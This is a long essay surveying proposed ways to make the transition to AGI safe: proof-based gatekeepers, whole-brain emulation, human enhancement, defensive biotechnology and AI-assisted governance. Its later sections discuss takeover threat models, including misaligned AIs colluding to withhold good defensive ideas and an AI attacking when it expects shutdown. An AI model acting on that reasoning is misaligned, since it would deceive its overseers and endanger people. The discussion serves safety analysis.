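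Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a chatbot's user can't inspect the computer the chatbot runs on. Hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it would help, though a buyer would still have to trust the factory or inspect its work.

Advocates expect AI to make the modelling easier. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, and results since then support him. He was much less hopeful about models of physics and biology, because experts had already spent millions of hours on them. AI might speed up that work, but the work would still require measurements and experiments as well as calculation. By the time AI was good enough to supply the models, it might already be dangerous.

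### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that ARIA could show advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees in important industries. These demonstrations were supposed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked such guarantees.

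The programme then had to adapt to rapid progress in AI. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leadership said it had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning because ordinary commercial models seemed likely to gain many of the necessary abilities soon.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, before it ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

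ARIA still hopes to verify physical systems such as power grids later, but for now it has moved much closer to the first proposal. That seems sensible, because proofs work best on software. It also means giving up, at least for the moment, on the part of the plan that most directly concerned other developers.

Those developers have little reason to accept the second proposal voluntarily. A company that waited for a good world model and a proof would fall behind one that released a general AI without them. The FAR.AI talk supports verified tools but describes them as uncompetitive replacements for general AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes to address this by making AGI illegal unless its developers can give quantitative safety bounds, much as companies must provide evidence that a drug is safe before selling it.

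Tegmark supports this with a small demonstration. His team trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into a readable program, and then proved that the program added all numbers correctly. The method might avoid the need to reason about the network itself. But addition has a short, exact specification, and most of what people want from an AGI doesn't. A government that passed Tegmark's law today would therefore probably ban AGI until somebody found a way to comply, and it would need other governments to do the same.

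## Emulating the brains of human researchers

A ban on AGI would allow more time, but someone would still have to work out how to make AGI safe. The decisive task that Arbital describes most fully is meant to give human researchers thousands of years to do this. It relies on whole-brain emulation, also called uploading, which means making a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would.

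In Arbital's example, the AI is a behaviorist genie, which doesn't model human minds but can build nanotechnology. The operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI has to design the device without simulating a whole human brain as a test. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

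Together the fifty emulations would do 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. If their developer is six months ahead of its rivals, each emulation would have 5,000 years to work, roughly the time since people invented writing. Half a million ordinary researchers could put in the same total hours during those six months, but none of them could follow an idea for longer than six months.

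Only the researchers' thinking would speed up, though. An experiment that takes a day on an ordinary computer would take 27 years of their time, and an hour's conversation with someone outside would take more than a year. Unless the genie also built them much faster computers, they would have 5,000 years for theory but only six months for everything else.

### Using fast copies as watchers

Rob Bensinger has suggested a version with thousands of fast copies of the best available thinkers, who would track AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He prefers this to melting GPUs because it destroys less and, more importantly to him, because the AI's part should be easier to align.

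Unlike the GPU-melting machines, a brain scanner can stay in one laboratory, and its makers can turn it off when the scanning is done. After that, people decide which projects are dangerous, and they can change their minds. Uploading volunteers also gives foreign governments less reason to attack than destroying their computers would.

But Bensinger's watchers have no bodies, so they would need a way to act on what they saw, and even a narrow intervention in another country's data centre might start a war. Arbital's researchers don't have to interfere with anyone, but this leaves their rivals free to continue working and the deadline unchanged. A developer might therefore want both groups, so that the watchers can extend the lead that the researchers depend on.

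### From a brain to a program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) reviews what has happened since and keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same behaviour as the brain, while an emulation has to produce it through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A developer who wants to trust the researchers' judgment in situations nobody has met before needs an emulation.

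To emulate a brain, technicians first preserve it with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. The slicing destroys the brain, so each of Arbital's fifty researchers would have to die unless the genie found another method.

Software then traces every cell from slice to slice. People correct its mistakes, such as joining two neurons into one or cutting off a branch halfway. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

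Modellers next have to give each cell a rule for how it behaves. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains how a group at Berkeley did this for the fruit fly in 2024. They used one of the simplest rules available, which in its basic form is

τ d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *I*.

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, *I* is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero. The number of synapses between two cells determines how strongly one affects the other. A cell excites or inhibits another depending on the chemical its synapses release, which another program predicted from the images.

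Finally, the modellers run the whole network. When the Berkeley group switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through several layers of cells to a motor neuron called MN9, which extends the fly's proboscis, as a real fly does when it finds something sweet. The model also predicted which cells in between would trigger the movement without any sugar. The researchers tested these predictions by using light to activate the cells in living flies, and some were right.

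### What researchers have mapped and run

The map behind that model covers the whole brain of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026. It has 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years spent correcting the software's mistakes, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026).

The mapping of mammalian brains is much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense reconstruction in a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or 0.2% of the brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of a brain. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

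The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping a single researcher's brain at that rate would still cost $8.6 trillion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a critical 2026 assessment, expects AI to take over the checking, which leaves the physical work. It estimates that scanning one brain in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes and a few billion dollars, if somebody can combine today's fastest optics with the best way of preparing tissue. Scanning fifty brains in a year would take 800,000 microscopes. The assessment describes many of these estimates, which were made with Claude's help, as rough.

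In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect that walked, cleaned itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model dated from 2024 and that only the link to a simulated body was new. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that a few output neurons control when a ready-made body turns, speeds up or extends its proboscis. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the brain model can coordinate six legs. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

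After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Two days later, a graduate student had one flying around in Minecraft, with GPT-6 Astra's help. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code behind such projects and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations he could check didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration admitted that it had learned only one track and failed on others.

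### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome can show that one neuron touches another forty times, but not how strong the signal is, how it changes when the animal learns, or what happens when a hormone-like chemical floods the area. The Berkeley group had to give every neuron in its fly model the same threshold and leak, because nobody can measure these for each cell. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons for nearly forty years and still can't emulate the worm faithfully.

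One remedy is to record the living brain and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain impossible in mammals for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply what they learn to larger brains.

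Learning is the hardest part to copy. Most current models keep every connection fixed. An emulation like that might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it would be useless for a research project of 5,000 years. How synapses change over hours and days depends on proteins and genes that most brain maps don't show. An emulation would also have to model these changes quite accurately. *Will whole brain emulation matter* notes that antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. It warns that a slightly wrong emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane".

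A small error in the emulation could grow over thousands of years. A researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute at MIT said scientists don't agree on what a "good enough" emulation would be, so the developer might not know when to stop testing.

### Whether emulations would come in time

Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guesses that the first human emulation might appear in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Arbital's proposal doesn't depend on that forecast because a powerful AI does the work, but much of that work is physical. *Will whole brain emulation matter* allows three to twelve months to find out how neurons change, since lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before experiments can start. Testing the method on mice and then scanning a person take another two to four months each.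 The total is about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and more likely over a year.

A developer with a six-month lead would therefore have used all of it before the first researcher woke up.

The 10,000-fold speedup is also doubtful. The assessment estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could run at most about five times faster than a person. The model has to update every neuron every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one update before they start the next. At 10,000 times normal speed, each update would have to finish in 10 nanoseconds. Light travels three metres in that time, so a signal couldn't cross a data centre.

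At five times normal speed, fifty emulated researchers would each get two and a half years of work from a six-month lead, or 125 researcher-years in total. The developer could get as much work by hiring 250 more people for those six months, and would save about $2 million an hour in computing, at the assessment's central estimate of $40,000 an hour per emulation.

Supporters can reply that Arbital's genie has nanotechnology and could build a computer much smaller and faster than a hall full of H100s, which might remove the limit on speed. But the genie would then have to be excellent at neuroscience, molecular engineering and chip design. Anyone who could build such computers could also run much more powerful AI on them. The proposal looks better if something else has already stopped rival projects, because a year's delay would then matter much less.

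### Showing others how brains work

Arbital itself lists a very detailed brain scan as a possible catastrophe. Such a scan might reveal how the cortex and cerebellum learn, and somebody could quickly use that to build a brain-like AI that didn't share human values.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) accepts that a true emulation would be very helpful, perhaps enough to end the danger from AI. But it argues that researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it, and that AI companies can use this partial understanding. It guesses that a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem makes things worse, and that most projects would stop in that range. It mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million that wants to find the brain's core algorithm.

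Some researchers think they could copy a brain without learning how it works, much as a photocopier can copy a page in a language its user can't read. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Sandberg discussed the danger that emulation would help AI research and concluded that it might not help very much. The essay responds that copying without understanding won't succeed in practice, because every plan that makes emulation look feasible leaves out some detail, and deciding what to leave out requires understanding. A tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which an AI company could then enlarge and train.

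Many researchers would use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, training the unknown parts until the whole emulation performs well. That weakens the main reason for trusting an emulation. The trained parts may do the same job as human neurons in a different way, so the result might seem human for thirty seconds and then become steadily less so.

In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one commenter defends brain mapping as a separate activity. The commenter thinks AI researchers can already learn most of what they want about the cortex from small studies, because its structure is fairly uniform. But the regions that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion contain thousands of different cell groups, and a full map might show alignment researchers which ones to study. Another commenter doubts that leaks matter while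 AI companies are progressing rapidly anyway. The essay's author replies that leaks would matter a great deal during a pause, when emulation research could quietly keep AI advancing.

These arguments mostly concern an open research field working over decades. A developer that used an AI to complete the emulation in a year would leak much less information. But the AI would have to learn how the brain works, which may be incompatible with the limits placed on it.

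### A genie that mustn't think about minds

Arbital's proposal is for an AI that must not model human minds to build machinery for running them. The AI could do this without contradiction by studying single neurons and small pieces of tissue, never considering what a whole brain is thinking. One commenter on such plans suggested that the AI should build only a general system for uploading living tissue, which people would test on increasingly complex animals before using it on a human.

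A test might show that the first emulated person is confused or has become unusually cruel. To find the fault, the genie would need to know how that person ought to think and feel, which its builders have forbidden it to learn. People could interview the emulation and compare it with what friends remember, but they might not be able to trace a change of character to an error in some protein.

Emulating a mouse first could show that the method preserves movement, memory and fear, but not whether it preserves honesty or patience with difficult mathematics. So the genie would probably have to learn more about people than Arbital's example suggests, or the developer would have to accept a higher chance of uploading someone badly.

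### Fifty people with unusual power

An accurate emulation would still be a person, but anyone who controlled the computer could copy, pause, edit or delete that person, and anyone who stole the file could do the same in secret. The philosopher Saad (2025) thinks people should consider the moral consequences of how they develop emulations well before any exist. Even the first tests raise moral questions, because every failed attempt may be somebody who suffers.

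Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the danger to computer security. Publishing the technology openly would probably make it safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but openness may be more dangerous if computers will always be insecure. They tentatively favour open research. Verified software would strengthen their case, but a developer racing its rivals would have a strong reason to keep the method secret.

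The emulated researchers might also become a threat. For every hour that passed outside, they would have more than a year to plan. They could improve their own minds and might damage their values in the process, or they might simply enjoy the power. One reader of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argued that amplified emulations would create extreme inequality, and that powerful groups in history have seldom treated weaker ones well. The essay accepts these risks because it holds that AI will kill everyone by default.

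The operators could reduce the danger by running the emulations more slowly, checking their work and keeping a way to stop them, but each measure would remove some of the advantage that made the proposal attractive. The operators would also be holding fifty people more or less as prisoners while asking them to save the world.

Even if all of this goes well, the researchers still have to solve alignment, as Arbital states. In an early talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon of MIRI similarly described emulation as a possible help in building safe AI, but not as a stable stopping point.

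How much 5,000 years would help depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If Christiano is right that researchers can make progress through many experiments on harmless systems, the fifty would spend most of their time waiting for results. If the problem mainly needs deep thought, they would have plenty of time for it. But Yudkowsky, who had seemed to favour theory, has since written that he doesn't expect solutions on paper to work either. He thinks people can't yet correctly predict how a dangerous system will behave from theory and tests on weak systems. Thinking faster would not make the fifty better at predicting this.

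### Raising human intelligence instead

Yudkowsky now tells humanity to "back off and augment". He wants AI developers to stop while people make themselves more intelligent by biological means, and to leave alignment to those augmented people. When somebody asked how they would solve it, he said they could do it however they liked once they were past "expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He has some ideas of his own but thinks any group that still needs his hints should wait and augment further.

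Human enhancement avoids several difficulties of emulation. Nobody has to die to take part, and an enhanced person still has a human brain and body and lives at the same speed as everyone else. No AI has to do the work, so it doesn't matter whether a limited one would be safe. But the gains would need to be very large to count as decisive by Arbital's definition.

Critics ask why Yudkowsky would trust such people. One commenter doubted that anyone who fears machines smarter than humans should be comfortable with people of IQ 300 who still have ordinary drives for status. Another replied that humans already care about each other to some degree and would probably continue to do so unless their brains were changed radically, whereas good behaviour in current AI may have nothing to do with caring about people. That difference seems real for modest enhancement, but it's much less reassuring for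 changes large enough to meet Arbital's standard, because nobody has seen what such people would be like.

Enhanced people might also speed up capabilities research. In the discussion of emulation, the commenter who defended brain mapping expected them to do better work on both alignment and capabilities, which would leave everyone in much the same position. They would help only if they had better judgment than today's researchers, so that more of them refused to build AI they couldn't control.

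The greatest obstacle to human enhancement is time. A supporter of emulation pointed out that you can test an emulated mouse right away, but you have to wait years to test an enhanced child and even longer to learn about side effects. A treatment for adults would be faster, but if enhancement works only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would be ready after about 25 years, and every AI developer in the world would have to hold back until then.

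## Defensive biotechnology

Protecting people from disease may be quicker than making them more intelligent, which could take decades. An engineered pandemic is one of the most discussed ways an AI or a small group of people could kill a very large number of others. Supporters of defensive biotechnology want to prevent this with tools that detect an outbreak early, keep a germ from spreading and protect people exposed to it.

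Few people call defensive biotechnology a decisive task by itself, since a country with perfect protection from disease could still build an AI that it can't control. Supporters make the smaller claim that it would remove one major danger, and that an AI much weaker than one able to design nanomachines could help with most of the work.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a report for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that, on current trends, within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would each be able to start a pandemic. His plan is for governments to delay that moment and meanwhile build defences that prevent nearly all infections.

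### The balance of attack and defence

A technology favours attack if doing harm with it is easier than preventing the harm. Esvelt compares two biological cases. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it. It favours defence because it takes many generations to spread, sequencing reveals it easily, and a second gene drive can overwrite it. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, by contrast, infected about a quarter of people in the United States within 100 days. People without symptoms could pass it on, and most countries failed to block it. An infection that spread more slowly than HIV would fall between these two, because a vaccine, once developed, could reach people faster than the infection.

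Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people should shift this balance deliberately. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. Buterin distrusts plans to save the world that give a few people extreme power and hope they use it wisely, and melting every GPU fits that description. An air filter, by contrast, protects everyone in the room without anyone first having to decide which people or projects are dangerous.

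### How much transmission the defences must prevent

Let *R* be the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If defences prevent a fraction *f* of those infections, each case leads to (1 − *f*)*R* new ones. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, so

*f* > 1 − 1/*R*.

For *R* = 3 the defences must prevent more than 67% of infections, and for *R* = 10 more than 90%. Several measures can combine to achieve this. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system of the airways by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles.

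These factors assume that everybody has every measure. Suppose instead that each measure covers only a share *c* of the infections that would otherwise happen. A measure that cuts transmission by a factor *k* where it is present then leaves 1 − *c*(1 − 1/*k*) of the total. If the gaps in one measure are unrelated to the gaps in the others, Buterin's three factors give these results:

| Coverage of each measure | New cases per case, starting from *R* = 3 | Starting from *R* = 10 |
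|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 3.47 |

At *R* = 10, the outbreak shrinks with 90% coverage and grows with 80%. The gaps in coverage would probably be related, since a poor district without air filters is likely to lack fast tests too. If the same fifth of infections escaped every measure, *R* would fall only from 10 to about 2.4.

Buterin had described what success might look like in an earlier essay, *d/acc* (2025). In his scenario, set in 2042, a virus that could have been five times worse than COVID-19 disappears within two months. Most buildings already filter their air. People carry devices that detect the virus, and 60% of them put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive. If those people stopped infecting anyone, transmission would fall by 60%. For the virus to die out, the filters would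 have to bring *R* below 2.5 on their own, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

### Finding an outbreak early

An ordinary PCR test detects a genetic sequence chosen in advance, so it can't find an unknown germ. Esvelt proposes instead to read all the genetic material in airport wastewater. Software would break the results into short fragments and count each kind every day. The fragments of a spreading germ become exponentially more common, first at one airport and then at others. The system could therefore raise an alarm before anyone felt ill, and without information about what the germ does.

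Esvelt estimated that the United States could monitor all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network would cost as little as tens of millions. SecureBio, which he co-founded, lists studies from 2024 and 2025 on how sensitive wastewater sequencing is, which sampling strategy detects a hidden threat soonest, and whether indoor air would work as well. AI could help distinguish a threat from the enormous number of harmless microbes in sewage, whose levels also rise and fall.

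Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If each case leads to three more after five days, an alarm raised 30 days sooner comes six rounds of infection sooner. The response would then begin with about 1/700 as many new cases.

### Why faster vaccine design gains little

Using AI to design vaccines faster would save at most a day, because scientists can already design one within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome. Testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution take much longer. The G7 countries set a target of 100 days for producing a vaccine, but Esvelt points out that omicron would have spread too quickly for a vaccine produced on that schedule to stop it.

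AI might save more time elsewhere, for example by running factories or predicting which candidates will fail, but trial volunteers would still have to wait to see whether the vaccine protected them. Governments could also stockpile drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Esvelt supports this but doesn't want to rely on it, because a capable attacker could choose something the stockpile doesn't cover.

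*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* disagrees about priorities and calls rapid vaccine deployment the most important opportunity. The two positions are closer than they look, because anything that slows an outbreak gives a vaccine more time. With *R* = 3 and five days between rounds of infection, one case would lead to about 3.5 billion new cases in the twentieth round, 100 days later, if there were enough people left to infect. With *R* = 1.5, it would lead to about 3,300. Halving transmission wouldn't end this outbreak, but it would slow it enough for the vaccine to arrive in time.

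### Air, light and protective equipment

Ventilation and filters already work against airborne disease. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when the system is running, and passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 in the cabin than in other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy.

Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres may be a better option. It kills germs in the air, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it doesn't get through the outer layer of the skin or eyes. Esvelt reports that each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre destroys about 90% of the germs it reaches. He estimates that lamps within the 2022 exposure limits would clear at least 80% of airborne germs in five minutes. They would do almost nothing in the second it takes a droplet to pass between two people talking,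 so he doubts that they could contain a new disease as contagious as measles. At the time, nobody had tested how much the lamps reduce transmission among people.

The lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres at the time. In an office with 15 square metres per worker, that comes to $1,500 to $3,000 per worker a year. Esvelt puts the cost of common infections in the United States at about $2,000 per worker a year, and lamps at work wouldn't prevent all of them, so the lamps would lose money for many employers. Light-emitting diodes could make the lamps much cheaper, but the diodes would first have to become at least 50 times more efficient. An AI good at materials science might help with that. The committees that set exposure limits would still want long safety studies before allowing brighter lamps.

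If a very deadly disease did spread, some people would have to keep working. By Esvelt's count, just over 10% of Americans supply food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing. He wants each of them to have a comfortable mask with a battery-powered pump and a filter, stored close enough to arrive within days. He calculates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might breathe in 10,000 infectious units, and that a good filter in perfect condition would reduce this to between 1 and 6. At an assumed $300 each, masks for 34 million people would cost about $10 billion. A rich country could afford this, but someone would have to order the masks before the emergency.

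### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a good reason for it. According to Esvelt, the companies that had agreed to screen orders this way supplied about 80% of the world market in 2022. Screening was voluntary, and it cost money because the software raised many false alarms experts had to examine. Esvelt recommended that governments make screening compulsory once a free system was available. He was helping to promote SecureDNA, a project to build an automatic system for checking encrypted orders without revealing a customer's trade secrets or the list of dangerous sequences.

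Screening mostly stops individuals. Esvelt says it can't block a well-resourced actor such as a state, and an AI that controlled its own factories would have resources too.

### Installing the defences

Much of the work on defensive biotechnology could begin today, because sequencing machines, filters and masks don't require a major invention. Deploying them requires money, factories, electricians and permission from the owners of millions of buildings. An AI that only designs things can't supply these, which is a problem for the idea of a limited AI doing the job.

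Buterin suggests making owners legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and other owners a reason to pay for security early. He also expects powerful AI to speed up the physical work. In the scenario he was criticising, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, the strongest AI covers fields with factories and solar panels by 2030. Buterin replies that the second-strongest AI should then be able to put sensors, lamps and filters into people's buildings. This is a good reply to that scenario, but it doesn't help if a dangerous AI or a human attacker is ready before the robots that would install this equipment.

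### What a trial with novices found

An AI that helps defenders with biology might also help attackers. The best experimental evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience.

The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, attempting five tasks that together modelled a dual-use procedure in virology. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so those filters can't explain the results. The staff who assessed the work didn't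 know which group it came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could be almost anything from a large reduction to a large increase in the success rate. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but chance could also explain that difference.

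Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the AI models more didn't do better at growing cells.

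This result makes it unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence of safety. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they had only four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

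The trial also studied beginners, whereas Esvelt's warning is about people who already have the skills. The same model may help experts much more, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Nor did the trial examine an AI that does biological research largely by itself, which is the most relevant case for the safety test.

### Whether a narrow biological model is safer

Training an AI only on biology would not remove the danger, even if the system were, like AlphaFold 2, very good at its subject and harmless in everything else, because biology itself is dual-use. A model that can judge how harmful an unfamiliar genetic sequence is would help a company screen its orders, but would be just as useful to someone looking for harmful sequences. Better biological skill may also fix the weaknesses that limited the chatbots in the trial. Hong and colleagues note that newer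 systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions.

The owner could keep such a model on a guarded server and let it return only an approval or a refusal. This would give it much the same protection as the boxed proof oracle, and the same weaknesses.

A better approach may be to choose work that involves no dangerous biology. An AI can improve a light-emitting diode, design a quieter filter or plan the delivery of masks without knowing how any virus works. These defences also protect against germs that nobody has identified. This part of defensive biotechnology does better on the safety test than most other candidates, because the developer can withhold the most dangerous knowledge from the AI and lose little of the benefit.

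### Other routes to catastrophe

Defences against disease don't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Buterin accepts that they also wouldn't stop other weapons in *AI 2027*, such as killer drones the size of mosquitoes. In the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski objects that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any people can think of and prepare for.

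Demski also argues that if the best AIs were all misaligned and working together, they could fail to build the defences that would stop them, or build poor ones. Tom Davidson, another commenter, replies that people might notice. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work. OpenAI today, he says, could do much more to prevent a concentration of power but suffers little for not doing so, because outsiders don't agree on what it ought to do. An AI could similarly appear helpful by offering useful projects while leaving out the few that mattered.

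They also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose, and would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson thinks a six-month lag matters little if installing physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. The central question seems to be how long a takeover would take. If the leading AI can win in weeks, nobody will have time to install the filters, but if it also needs years of construction, defenders with slightly weaker AI can keep building too.

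Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions. A single AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or persuade people they have nothing to defend against. Verified software would help meet the second condition. The other two are political, and the choice of lamps and filters has little effect on them.

His fallback argument is that defences might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, if they gave its attack a good chance of partly failing. Suppose the AI values complete victory at 1, defeat at 0 and the peaceful alternative at *s*. It gains by attacking only if its chance of victory is greater than *s*. Defences that lower this chance from 99% to 70% would deter an AI that valued peace at 0.8, but not one that expected its developers to shut it down next week and so valued peace at close to 0. They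 also wouldn't deter people who don't care whether they survive, which is why Esvelt says the only way to deter such people is to convince them that their attack will fail.

Yudkowsky doubts that defence will keep up even when it is possible. In the same discussion, he asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots before the delusions became a problem. He adds that even after COVID-19, governments didn't shut down risky virus research or invest massively in fast defences. The record since 2020 supports Yudkowsky here, though Buterin could point to falling prices and to AI that does more of the work.

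Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. The objection to his 2023 essay that he found most convincing was that superintelligence may arrive in about six years, before people can build these defensive technologies. If liability laws weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Such a cut would be far more drastic than installing filters, but much milder than permanently melting every GPU.

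Defence can still reduce how much such an act has to achieve. In Shah's terms, good protection against disease raises *F*, the ability at which an AI with bad aims could kill everyone, and leaves *T*, the ability needed for useful work, about the same. Developers could then run and learn from a wider range of systems, and a pause would need to cover only the strongest ones.

The size of this benefit depends on who the attacker is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40%, and attacks with disease account for a quarter of it. Perfect defences would lower it to 30% if no attacker switched to another method, which is a large gain but well short of Arbital's example of moving from a 10% to a 90% chance of a good outcome. A superintelligence would probably switch, making the gain smaller, but a small group whose only dangerous skill is in biology may have no other method.

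## AI-assisted governance

Even if good defences mean that a pause has to cover only the strongest AI systems, the developers of those systems still have to accept it. AI-assisted governance means using AI to help people reach such an agreement and keep it, by helping the public understand the danger, helping governments and companies agree on limits, checking whether they comply, and enforcing the limits if they don't.

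In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the general case for speeding up protective AI tools. They argue that companies will build many useful tools anyway, but perhaps some months after the tools become possible. When AI is advancing quickly, that delay could mean a protective tool arrives after the danger it is meant for. A group can usually speed up a tool alone, for example by collecting training data or writing a benchmark, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need everyone's consent. They think perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be concentrating on protective applications of AI.

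### Public understanding

Two governments that disagree about whether the next AI model could escape its developers' control will struggle to agree on a response. Forethought suggests that an AI forecaster with a strong record and the trust of both governments could bring their expectations closer together. Other AI systems could check facts for the public.

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky gave an example of this kind that he considers too weak. Someone might deploy GPT-4, then unreleased, on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thought this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop a rival such as Facebook's AI laboratory.

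AI has since become a better persuader than the best people researchers could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

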